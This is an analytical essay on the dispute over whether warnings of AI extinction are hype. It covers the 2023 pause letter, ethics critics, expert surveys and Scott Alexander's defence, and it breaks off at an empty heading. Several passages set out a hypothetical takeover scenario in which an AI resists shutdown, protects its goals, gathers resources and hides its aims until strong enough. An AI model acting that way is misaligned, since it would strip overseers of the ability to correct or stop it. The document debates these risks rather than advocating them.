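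Exaggeration can also do direct harm. In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic argues that overstating AI's capabilities has encouraged its use in war and health care before it is ready. He adds that people unfamiliar with the technology tend to accept its output even when it is wrong. An officer who believes AI is close to outthinking humanity has less reason to doubt a facial recognition match.

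This argument doesn't require anyone to be lying, so it is stronger than the accusation that the warnings are a marketing trick. But it combines a claim about human responsibility with a claim about what the models can do, and only the second could justify dismissing the danger. A laboratory whose model escaped and did damage would be as responsible as a police department that trusts bad software, so one can insist on human responsibility and still take the danger seriously. Bender and Hanna's comparison of the models to a Magic 8 Ball was open to dispute when they made it, and it does not fit the models of 2026, which solve research problems that human experts had failed to solve.

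### The pause letter and its first citation

The dispute came to public attention with the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. The institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. It also asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda, automate all jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace humanity, or risk losing control of civilisation. Ethics scholars had been working on propaganda and job automation for years.

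More than 1,100 people had signed the petition by the evening of 28 March, according to *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. They included Elon Musk, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and several philosophers. A few early signatures were fake, including that of China's president, Xi Jinping. The institute's page now shows 31,810 signatures.

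The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" begins by stating that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, "as shown by extensive research". A footnote lists twelve works alphabetically by author. The first two are *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. *Stochastic Parrots* argued that language models absorb the prejudices of the web text they learn from. Fewer than 15 percent of Wikipedia's contributors were women or girls, for example, and 67 percent of Reddit's users were men. Google told its employees to take their names off the paper, and Gebru lost her job in the dispute that followed, though Google maintains that she resigned.

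The institute also claimed that AI was becoming competitive with humans at general tasks, citing the OpenAI and Microsoft papers on GPT-4 that Bender and Hanna later called junk science.

The four authors replied on 31 March through the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru had founded after leaving Google. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them as agreeing with some of the letter's recommendations, which they said "are overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype". They objected in particular to the phrase "powerful digital minds", arguing that such language deceives people into thinking a sentient being is behind the text. They thought the danger came from the companies that claimed to be building these minds.

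They named three present harms, which PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reproduces: worker exploitation and data theft, the explosion of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also attacked the letter's fatalism. The drafters had written about giving society a chance to adapt, and about the disruptions "that AI will cause", as if nobody had a choice. The four replied that the race to build larger models was "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive", and that people could decide otherwise. This was perhaps their best point, but it is also an argument for a pause, since a pause is possible only if people control the process.

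Other researchers the institute had cited disagreed with one another. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut, had co-written a paper arguing that AI already in use could worsen existential threats such as nuclear war and climate change. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks," she says in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, stood by the letter. Mitchell complained that nobody knew what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, and that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute, but Max Tegmark, the institute's president, called the idea of a plot to slow down competitors "quite hilarious" and said that Musk had no role in drafting the letter.

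### The institute's answer

The Future of Life Institute published *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) on the same day as the four authors' reply. One question was whether the letter just fuels AI hype. The staff answered that current systems already rivalled humans at many tasks, that commercial laboratories openly aimed at AGI, and that no natural law forbade it. "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this," they added, but if they were right, the consequences would be profound. They proposed measuring a model's power by the computation used to train it, which partly meets Mitchell's complaint. They listed discrimination, misinformation, damage to workers and concentrated economic power as present harms, and said that these and the risks of AGI "are not mutually exclusive challenges".

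Tegmark defended the citation more narrowly, telling Reuters that citing people only means claiming that they endorse the sentence in question. By that standard the citation was a mistake, because the sentence is about systems with human-competitive intelligence, a description the four authors rejected. Their paper does show that language models can harm people, so the institute could have cited it for a plainer sentence about risk.

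The two sides agreed on more than their tone suggests. Both wanted watermarks and other ways to tell real media from synthetic, which the four had already proposed in 2021. The institute asked for outside audits, liability for harm and more transparent systems, and the four asked for rules on transparency and accountability. The institute said decisions of this size must not be left to "unelected tech leaders", and the four refused to adjust to the priorities of "a few privileged individuals". They disagreed about the pause and about labour. The four wanted rules against exploitative working practices, while the institute discussed work mainly as something AI might abolish.

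Another critical reply, *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, also accepted that misinformation, safety and effects on work were real problems, but said the letter misdescribed all three.

### Whittaker and Hinton

The dispute became more personal in May, when Hinton told CNN that Gebru's concerns were less "existentially serious" than a machine takeover. Within days, Meredith Whittaker answered in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*. She had left Google in 2019 after organising employees against a contract to build machine vision for military drones. Whittaker says the company forced her out, and Google says she chose to go.

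Whittaker called Hinton's interviews an "autumn-years redemption tour" by a man who had not supported colleagues when they took risks to oppose the company. Hinton had told CNN that it was easier to voice concerns after leaving. Whittaker, who preferred to organise workers inside companies, doubted that it was more effective. She also argued that present harms are "existential" because they threaten the existence of the people they affect most, including Black people, women, disabled people and precarious workers. She said a superintelligent machine frightens rich men because they would no longer be the most powerful entities in the world. She saw no evidence that large models had "the spark of consciousness", and pointed out that people could still unplug the servers.

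Hinton told Rolling Stone India that summer that he had not dealt with Gebru at Google, and that he had kept quiet about her dismissal because colleagues he trusted disagreed about it. He still considered replacement by smarter machines "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination", but said that bias and discrimination were happening now and that people needed to confront them urgently.

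Whittaker's complaint about solidarity is fair, since Hinton confirms that he stayed silent, but it has no bearing on how likely a takeover is. Her remark about consciousness does not answer Hinton's point, because a machine could outplan people without feeling anything. The reply that people could unplug the servers is more serious, though it assumes that operators would notice the danger in time and be willing to lose the business. A takeover that killed everyone would also kill the people Whittaker was defending, so she and Hinton could not settle which danger matters more without estimating how likely a takeover is.

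### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority" like pandemics and nuclear war. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but none of Meta's leaders. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that a preamble to the statement said people found it difficult to speak about AI's most severe risks. The press release also called it crucial to address harms that people already feel, but the signed statement, which critics responded to, did not include that line.

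Bender and Hanna connected the statement to the voluntary commitments that AI companies made at the White House that summer. They called the commitments toothless. They also objected that the companies' promise to curb "the most significant" risks hinted at an apocalypse and left out harms such as wage theft by management software.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, developed the point about cost in Undark. He knew many of the signatories and thought most of them sincere. But he argued that fixing biased products, cutting energy use or protecting displaced workers would cost companies a great deal, while "mitigating extinction" might require only white papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic laboratories. He also thought doomsaying was great marketing, because a business that hears AI could end the world will fear being left behind without it. His argument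 about cost applies to a statement that asked for nothing specific, but not well to the pause letter, because a six-month halt would have been expensive for the leading companies.

Four AI researchers, one of them a vice president at Google, argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that extinction is unlikely. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and their colleagues assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence is possible and ask how it could wipe out humanity. They write that one species drives another to extinction by competing for resources, by hunting, or by changing the climate or habitat that the other needs. Because AI depends on people for power stations, chips and cables, they argue, a superintelligence would have reason to keep people alive until machines had automated the whole economy, including mining and shipping. It could kill with weapons only if governments gave it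 control of them. The researchers call each such step a checkpoint at which people could notice the danger and intervene. To stop an AI from manipulating people into taking these steps, they recommend training and better software, which already work against scams.

They also compared the extinction argument to Pascal's wager, in which the threat of eternal damnation outweighs every other consideration, however unlikely it is that God exists. Governments can pass only a limited number of laws each year, and similar limits explain why they spend little on deflecting asteroids. They were willing for research on existential risk to continue, but wanted it to rank below climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. As an example of a direct conflict between goals, they said that limiting the open release of models might prevent a rogue AI, but would also make AI systems less transparent and help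 monopolies.

The checkpoints are useful because they give both sides something to watch. But they protect people only if companies and armies stop at them, and those that gain from each step may not want to. The comparison with Pascal works against someone who argues from a tiny probability. To answer someone who puts the risk at one in ten, the critics would have to show that the estimate is wrong.

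### The TESCREAL argument

The reply to the pause letter had mentioned that the institute subscribed to longtermism, a philosophy that gives great moral weight to the far future because so many people may live in it. In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres expanded this remark into a theory of the whole movement's origins. They named it TESCREAL, after seven overlapping ideologies that Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) list as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Followers of the first four hope that technology will take people beyond their present bodies, minds or planet. Rationalism here means the community around Yudkowsky's writings on clear thinking.

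*The TESCREAL bundle*, by Gebru and Torres, traces this family of ideas to the twentieth-century eugenics movement, which wanted to improve the human stock. They argue that the same ambition, with some of the same contempt for people considered less capable, motivates the attempt to build AGI. In their view, the promise that AGI will bring paradise and the warning that it will bring doom come from the same source, and companies talk about safety to avoid answering for the harm they do now. They also argue that nobody can test a machine that is supposed to do everything, so they want researchers to build systems for specific tasks, such as reading X-rays, that testers can check against those tasks.

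There is evidence for part of the genealogy. Konstantinou, in *Move Fast and Kill All Humans*, writes that the young Yudkowsky hoped to create superhuman minds that would colonise the galaxy and fill "the stars with fun and wonder". Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, finds a similar hope in books by the futurists Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who imagined technology freeing the mind from the body.

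The main objection is that the origin of an idea does not settle whether it is true. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, two leading eugenicists, developed the statistics of correlation, and ethics scholars now use correlations to show that software discriminates. Galton's politics do not invalidate their findings. The danger from a very capable machine likewise depends on what the machine would do, not on who first worried about it. People can also fear extinction without accepting longtermism, because it would kill the eight billion people alive today.

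The origins of an idea can still matter when it rests on the judgement of those who hold it. People who have wanted superintelligence since their teens may be too quick to believe that it is close, which is a reason to discount their forecasts, but not the published arguments of others. Yudkowsky's change of mind is mixed evidence of this bias. He gave up a cherished hope, which is not what we would expect from wishful thinking, but he still believed that superintelligent machines are possible.

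The theory is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the warnings are a sales technique. If the fear grew out of beliefs that people held before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, the companies did not invent it to sell chatbots. Philip Ball takes the other view in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, a Prospect article whose standfirst calls extinction a story that the AI industry itself has imposed. A critic can combine the two views by saying that companies found an old belief useful, but that claim is about the belief's effects and needs its own evidence.

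### A review of 81 papers

Bareis and colleagues examined the arguments about AI and existential risk in peer-reviewed journals. On 27 September 2024 they searched two large academic databases, Scopus and Web of Science, and found 233 items. They kept 81 after removing duplicates and papers that mentioned the subject only briefly. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper, looking for the assumptions that made a future without human control seem plausible.

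Many papers defined AI by comparing it with humans and measured its progress by games and benchmarks. A considerable share assumed that AI would become conscious, sentient or self-aware, without explaining how more computing power would cause this. The papers often didn't define AGI clearly. Numerical forecasts were common. One paper gave AGI a 5 percent chance of arriving within a few years, and another concluded that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100. The reviewers argue that such numbers make speculation look precise and give authors the standing of experts.

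Bareis and colleagues were most struck that almost none of the papers discussed the chips, electricity, money, politics or ownership that AI depends on. One exception was a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, who argued that an intelligence explosion would run into physical limits and falling research productivity, and that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. The team concluded that the futures in these papers were closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible outcomes that policymakers should prioritize.

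The review should correct anyone who thinks peer review alone separates science from hype, including Bender and Hanna, who recommend peer-reviewed scholarship to policymakers. But its search excluded preprints and blog posts, where safety researchers publish much of their work, and the reviewers acknowledge that the databases do not cover every view in the field. They can fairly say that many journal papers argue badly for existential risk, but a bad argument does not make its conclusion false. Their point about consciousness is decisive only against papers whose arguments depend on consciousness. The papers' neglect of economics matters more, because a forecast that ignores the supply of chips and power can easily be wrong by decades. The error can go in either direction, though, since heavy investment speeds up development.

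### Seymour's thermostat

*AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch*, by the writer Richard Seymour, made the most philosophical version of the case in Jacobin in September 2026. Seymour was responding to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic with a warning of extinction. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, supported Coxon and put the chance of AI-driven extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Seymour calls such statements criti-hype but does not doubt that the two believe them. He notes that similar fears helped to justify founding OpenAI in 2015. The danger becomes a reason to build AI, because people who consider themselves conscientious would rather build it first than leave it to others.

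Having given up the claim of bad faith, Seymour needs to show that the warning is mistaken. He fairly describes the scenario behind it, in which training might leave a system with a goal that its designers did not intend. The system would then have reasons to avoid being switched off, protect the goal from changes, gather resources, and hide all this until it was strong enough to act. Seymour answers that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat does. He sees it as a fixed mathematical function that has no inner life and runs only when someone uses it. Researchers may talk as if it had goals because this predicts its behaviour, an approach that the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. But Seymour argues that a goal in this sense is only a regularity that observers have noticed, which cannot cause anything or produce further goals. He says the extinction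 argument wrongly moves from goals that merely describe behaviour to goals that cause it.

The thermostat is a poor example for his purpose. It has no desires, yet its setting is a physical state that controls the boiler, and a wrong setting will overheat the house. A chess program has no inner life either. Its programmers specify only what counts as winning, and the program itself selects the moves, defending a knight on one and giving up a pawn on the next. These are subgoals in the only sense the extinction argument needs, because the program selects them as steps that lead to the result. The same kind of selection could favour avoiding shutdown, if a system can represent shutdown and being switched off would stop it from finishing its task.

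The fact that the function is fixed does little to rule out lasting aims. A computer processor's circuits are fixed too, but it can run a program that pursues one aim for weeks. A language model that works as an agent writes down plans and results and rereads them at the next step, so an aim can persist in the notes while the model stays the same. Seymour also concedes that treating models as if they had goals predicts their behavior well in a range of tested circumstances. Such predictions are most of what matters to someone who has to control the system, because a model that resists being switched off, as predicted, is a problem for its operator whether or not it wanted anything.

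Philosophers had a version of this argument in the comments under the Daily Nous post in March 2023. Marcus Arvan pointed out that the ghosts in Pac-Man have no real desires and still threaten the player. A graduate student gave a better reply than Seymour's, arguing that the chatbots of the time showed goal-like behaviour only in response to particular prompts and only until the session ended, so nobody had reason to fear long-term plans. This objection is about how stable the behaviour is, which experiments can test. Kenny Easwaran thought it held for the systems so far but might fail for systems that interact with the world through more than text.

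Even if models have no inner goals, it does not follow that they pose no danger. They may lack the consistent, hidden aims that the worst scenarios require, but only tests of their behaviour can show that. Seymour's other claim, that the warnings attract investment whatever the speakers intend, does not depend on the thermostat comparison.

Other writers on the left disagreed with him in the same month. Two days earlier, Futrelle (2026) had argued in The Nation, in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, that recent reports of AI's destructive power were grounds for fear and aggressive regulation. Jacobin itself had already published Garrison Lovely's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), which accepts that AI poses existential risks, including extreme disruption of the labour market. Lovely proposes taking on the AI industry's concentrated power, which Gebru and her colleagues had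 also called for in 2023.

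## The safety researchers' answer

Seymour granted that the people who warn of extinction mean what they say. Many critics do not grant this, and in October 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, set out to refute them. AI companies had begun calling for a coordinated slowdown, and cynics saw this as a trick to raise share prices. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, describes three versions of the accusation: that the companies are advertising, that they want to distract the press from harms such as plagiarism and water use, and, in the most popular version, that they hope governments will let only a few big firms build AI.

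Alexander calls all three "clearly false" and gives three reasons. AI experts with no ties to the big companies are just as worried as those with ties. The company leaders who warn about AI gave the same warnings before they had companies. And the plots would be "incredibly dumb" if they were real.

The first two reasons count against the motive claim but do little to weaken the promotion claim, which does not depend on what the speaker believes. Only the third reason concerns how the warnings affect a company.

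### Experts outside the companies

Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared a Turing Award. Hinton and Bengio both began warning the public about AI in 2023, while LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion, says he isn't worried. If the warnings were a sales technique, one would expect them to come from LeCun.

Alexander also points to people who left the industry. Paul Christiano quit OpenAI in 2021 to found a non-profit that works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He later spoke of a "50/50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that in September 2026 Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

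Many employees of AI companies share this worry. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI firms signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that AI development might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing AI development. A plot involving that many people would be hard to keep secret, although employees who own shares could benefit from a warning without being part of a plot.

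Some of Alexander's outsiders are less independent than they look. He writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until he quit to speak out. Christiano co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and in mid-2017 the two were OpenAI's entire safety team. Because they developed their views together, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be.

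Critics say something similar about the whole community. In the newsletter essay *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices*, Sam (2026) blames the laboratories' conduct on an ideology they share. Some effective altruists are uneasy too. One commenter on Akash's forum post *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* observed that the front-runners in the feared race to AGI were all "AI Safety companies". Another thought effective altruists might have to set aside their "all-too-close ties to the AI industry".

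When people who warn about AI share training and donors, their agreement is weaker evidence, but it is still evidence. Experts in most fields have studied together, and Hinton, Bengio and LeCun still disagree about the risk despite having much of their background in common. Funding is a bigger problem when it depends on the conclusion, as it does for a non-profit whose donors give because they fear AI.

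### What the surveys measure

Alexander's broadest evidence is a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, and her co-authors found that over half saw at least a 10 percent chance of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". About 72 percent wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

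The wording also covers a world in which people survive but machines permanently run everything, so a headline about AI wiping out humanity misreports the answers. Grace and her co-authors had also tried several wordings in their previous survey. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes that survey as nearly identical to the one before it. According to their paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), each participant answered one of three questions. One asked about AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment, another about this happening because humans could not control advanced AI, and a third about the next 100 years. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent for the 1,321 people who answered the first question, so a minority must have given very high numbers.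 If Alexander's figure comes from the same question, the median at least doubled in a year.

People who already worry about extinction may be more willing to spend time on questions about it. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers in 2023, and 2,778 took part, roughly one in seven. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* offers an extreme case of self-selection, since the median person in a Harvard audience put the risk between 40 and 60 percent before the event began. Grace and her co-authors checked for this bias and report in the journal version of the AI Impacts paper that most groups responded at similar rates, but the most worried people in every group could still have been the ones who replied.

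Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collects objections from researchers whom AI Impacts had invited to take its survey in 2023. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined after reading the questions because some required respondents to assume that somebody will eventually build a machine better than humans at every task, which not every researcher believes. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey did not specify how human extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell, who ignores most e-mail from strangers and did not respond to the invitation, pointed out that AI Impacts had left out FAccT and AIES, the two main conferences on AI ethics.

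Several critics also mentioned that AI Impacts had taken money from effective altruist organisations. Grace replied that at least one survey should ask whether researchers consider existential risk a concern. She added that she had written at length about the arguments against expecting extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people think.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026), a University College London survey, asked a different question and got very different results. In the summer of 2024, the team invited 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers, and it analysed 4,260 responses. The response rate of 7.6 percent counts everyone who started the survey, but only about 5 percent finished it. When asked the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3.4 percent named existential risk. Malicious use came first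 with 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs, and 5.1 percent named hype. In all, 87 percent thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

Both results can be right, since a researcher can put the chance of disaster at 10 percent and still name fraud as the main worry. But someone who seriously believed there was a one-in-ten chance of extinction or permanent subjugation would probably mention it first. Many of Grace's participants may have given a number because she asked for one, without having thought much about it.

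On the other hand, 3.4 percent understates how many researchers worried about losing control, because O'Donovan and colleagues put "alignment and control" (4 percent), "advanced AI" (2 percent) and "disempowerment" (1 percent) in separate categories. Both surveys also date from 2024. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) covers a newer survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI.

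The London data support Alexander's main point. Researchers in companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI, and more likely to name hype as their chief concern (7 percent against 4). These results would be unlikely if the industry were manufacturing alarm, although "companies" here covers far more than the few laboratories whose leaders issue the warnings.

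### Are the researchers' guesses evidence?

Dietterich doubted that most participants in Grace's survey were doing a careful risk analysis, and nobody asked them to justify their numbers. Estimating the chance of extinction takes more than knowing how to train a neural network, because it also depends on how companies, armies and governments behave. Another survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. Safety researchers can use this to explain why some experts are calm, but it also makes the estimates of worried experts less valuable.

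The numbers are unstable as well. In the 2023 survey, AI researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. The release of ChatGPT between the surveys gave them reason to change their minds, but an estimate that moves 13 years in a single year is a rough guess. Hinton's figures vary too. *The Problem* (Bensinger, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2025) quotes him giving a 10 percent chance of humanity's end within 20 years, and elsewhere putting the risk at more than 50 percent.

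The guesses still have some value. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI experts underestimated its pace but did better than superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events. But those forecasts were about capabilities, which researchers can watch improve, and nobody has a record of predicting extinction. The surveys are therefore better evidence that concern is common among academics than that the probability is 5 or 10 percent, and they help more against the motive claim than against the exaggeration claim. Researchers also differ a good deal in how concerned they are. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on interviews with 25 leading researchers from companies and universities, describes the field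 as divided over the risks of AI that improves itself.

Sociologists have a further reason for caution about outside experts' opinions. Donald MacKenzie described a "certainty trough" in how people judge technology. Those who build a technology know its faults and are unsure about it. People one step away, who see the results but not the faults, are the most certain. Those who distrust the whole enterprise are more doubtful again. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that AI fits this pattern.

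If they are right, a professor who does not build the largest models may be surer of what these models can do than the engineers who build them. The agreement of outsiders would then be weaker support than Alexander supposes. But the theory does not predict whether the professor will be too certain of danger or too certain of safety. The London survey also did not test the theory directly, because three-quarters of the participants worked in universities or research organisations and the team did not single out those who build frontier models. The company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* do sound unsure, as the theory predicts of people close to a technology. They called it "hard to predict" how much automated research would speed up progress.

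### Old warnings and costly acts

Alexander's second reason is based on dates, and his first example is Amodei. On 27 October 2013, Amodei met with Yudkowsky and others to discuss strategy for the risk from superintelligence, and a 62-page record of the discussion survives. At the time, OpenAI and Anthropic did not exist, and Amodei did not work in the technology industry.

By 2017 he was an ordinary employee of OpenAI. In a podcast interview that July, he said that he worked mainly on safety, that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect it, and that he hoped they could learn to cooperate. The same year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as an adviser. According to a New Yorker article that Alexander quotes, Hedley proposed a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman,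 OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

Amodei's 2026 call for companies to slow down together therefore resembles a plan he was pursuing nine years earlier, when his employer apparently saw no commercial use for it. This is good evidence that he did not invent the danger to sell Anthropic's products.

Amodei gave up nothing by taking part in the 2013 discussion, but it is useful evidence because he had no company to promote. Resignations are a different kind of evidence. People who give something up for a belief probably hold it, and the more they give up, the stronger the evidence. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to disparage the company, although this could have cost him $2 million in equity. He then founded a non-profit that warns about AI, and he puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about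 80 percent. Coxon probably gave up even more when he left Anthropic.

Hinton gave up less. He was 75 when he left Google and could have retired anyway, though he has cited his departure in reply to Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who blames large companies for spreading the fear of extinction. A critic could say that Kokotajlo has since made a career of warning people, but he could have started a career without risking as much. Anger at his employer or a principled commitment to free speech might also explain why he refused to sign, but not why he has devoted himself to AI risk since.

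These acts make it very hard to argue that everyone who warns of extinction is pretending. They are not evidence that the warnings are correct, because people have sacrificed far more than $2 million for false beliefs. They also mainly show the sincerity of the people who left, since an executive who stays and earns a fortune has made no similar sacrifice.

An executive can also be both sincere and self-interested. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, compares Amodei's words with Anthropic's conduct. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that within six to 12 months AI models "could be capable of taking over the entire internet". Legum finds his remedies weak and sees no real sign that Anthropic is holding back its own models. This doesn't prove insincerity, since a company that stops alone may hand the lead to its rivals. But a rule that binds everyone would also protect Anthropic's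 position, so Amodei could support one out of conscience, self-interest or both, and outsiders can't tell which.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has a different complaint. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he is shocked that people in the laboratories do believe in the danger and are still building at full speed. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the view that employees who think their company is recklessly building a world-ending technology should quit and tell the world. Alexander opposes it and wants to keep open a plan in which the more careful companies build dangerous AI first and use their lead to make it safer. Buterin sees this plan as equivalent to an openly nationalist race for AI, because in both cases the people in front accelerate on the grounds that they are the good guys.

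Alexander's position here is in tension with his earlier essay. Some of his best evidence of sincerity comes from people who quit and spoke out, and outsiders will see less of that evidence if employees follow his advice.

### Would the plot be bad business?

The third reason is the only one that could answer the promotion and capture claims. It seems plausible, because few firms have advertised a product by warning that it might kill customers. Such a warning also invites lawsuits and attention from regulators, and may put off cautious buyers. If the company loses business because of the warning, that is also evidence of sincerity, just as a resignation is. But companies sometimes adopt foolish plans, and a company can profit from a warning without having planned to.

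Anthropic's preparations to sell shares to the public show how hard it is to classify a warning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #193*, quotes Anthropic's revised S-1, the document that US companies file before such a sale. In it, Anthropic tells investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. The sentence deserves more trust than a blog post would, because US law penalises misleading statements in these documents. Mowshowitz finds it highly scary, but an investor might take it as a promise that the product is about to become much better. A week earlier, in *AI #192* (2026), he had noted that Anthropic's messaging to investors differs from its other rhetoric.

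### When motives matter

Safety researchers complain that talk of motives lets critics avoid the argument about risk. Alexander had already quarrelled over this with the psychologist Steven Pinker, whom he accused of personal attacks. Pinker denied it and said he had mainly given reasons why AI might not be so dangerous. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, still called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable", but promised to answer those reasons. The exchange was rude, but it had reached questions that bear on whether AI is dangerous by November, when Pinker continued it with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), a long essay on intelligence, consciousness, altruism and rationality.

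The complaint is fair against critics who only allege a motive, but not against Bender, Seymour or Richards and his colleagues, who all argued about what AI is or can do. Safety advocates also examine their opponents' motives. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) sort skeptics' arguments by "the type of mistaken thinking involved" and promise to "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics". They later say that they cannot comment in good faith on whether any skeptic has an ulterior motive, which is the better policy. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argues that industry insiders with ulterior motives are promoting the attacks on people who warn about AI. He concedes that the groups spreading the warnings are also well funded, and that any powerful interest group deserves skepticism.

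Bringing up motives is a fallacy when the speaker has given an argument that others can check. Suppose Amodei argues that a certain way of training a model will lead it to resist being switched off, and publishes the experiment. Other researchers can repeat it and will get the same result whatever his motives. A psychological explanation of his belief would not refute the argument either. Andrew Ng (2025), in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, explores why some people who know AI well warn of extinction, and says that a few entrepreneurs have used the supposed dangers to interest investors. Such an inquiry is reasonable for someone who has already shown that the warnings are false, but it cannot help to show that they are.

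Testimony is different, because the listener has to take the speaker's word. The software engineer Ian Duncan defends asking about a speaker's interests under the heading "A reference check is not an ad hominem" in *Who Owns the Machines?* (2026), and he is right about this kind of case. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new model is dangerous. An expert who has seen the private tests would warn 80 percent of the time if it were dangerous and 20 percent of the time if it were not. A warning from this expert should raise the listener's estimate to about 31 percent, since 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.18) is 0.31. But if the expert gains from warnings and would issue one 80 percent of the time whether or not the model is dangerous, the listener learns nothing from the warning and should stay at 10 percent.

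The estimate does not fall below 10 percent, which many versions of the hype charge get wrong. Learning that a witness is biased removes a reason to believe in the danger, but it is not evidence of safety. The discount also applies to everyone with a stake, as O'Donovan and colleagues recommend, so it covers LeCun's reassurances as well as Amodei's warnings.

How much to discount a company's warning depends on whether the warning helps or hurts the company, so the claim about motives cannot be judged entirely separately from the claims about effects. A chief executive who issues a warning deserves more trust than usual if warnings drive away customers, because it goes against the company's interest, and less if they attract investors or favourable laws.

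Most public warnings mix argument with testimony. Anyone can examine Hinton's reasons for thinking that machines could take over, but his 10 percent estimate is a personal judgement. Claims about models that a company has not released are almost all testimony, since outsiders cannot run the tests. Amodei has proposed that leading companies give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to their models and training. Legum objects that it is unclear what this would look like in practice. If evaluators could publish their findings, though, the public could judge whether a model is dangerous without guessing at a chief executive's motives.

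## Skeptics, industry and politicians who make the same charge

Most ethics scholars who call extinction warnings hype want governments to regulate AI companies more strictly. Some people who make the same charge want less regulation, and others think the warnings misjudge the technology. By autumn 2026, these other critics included a Turing Award winner, a White House adviser and the president of the United States.

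### Technical skeptics

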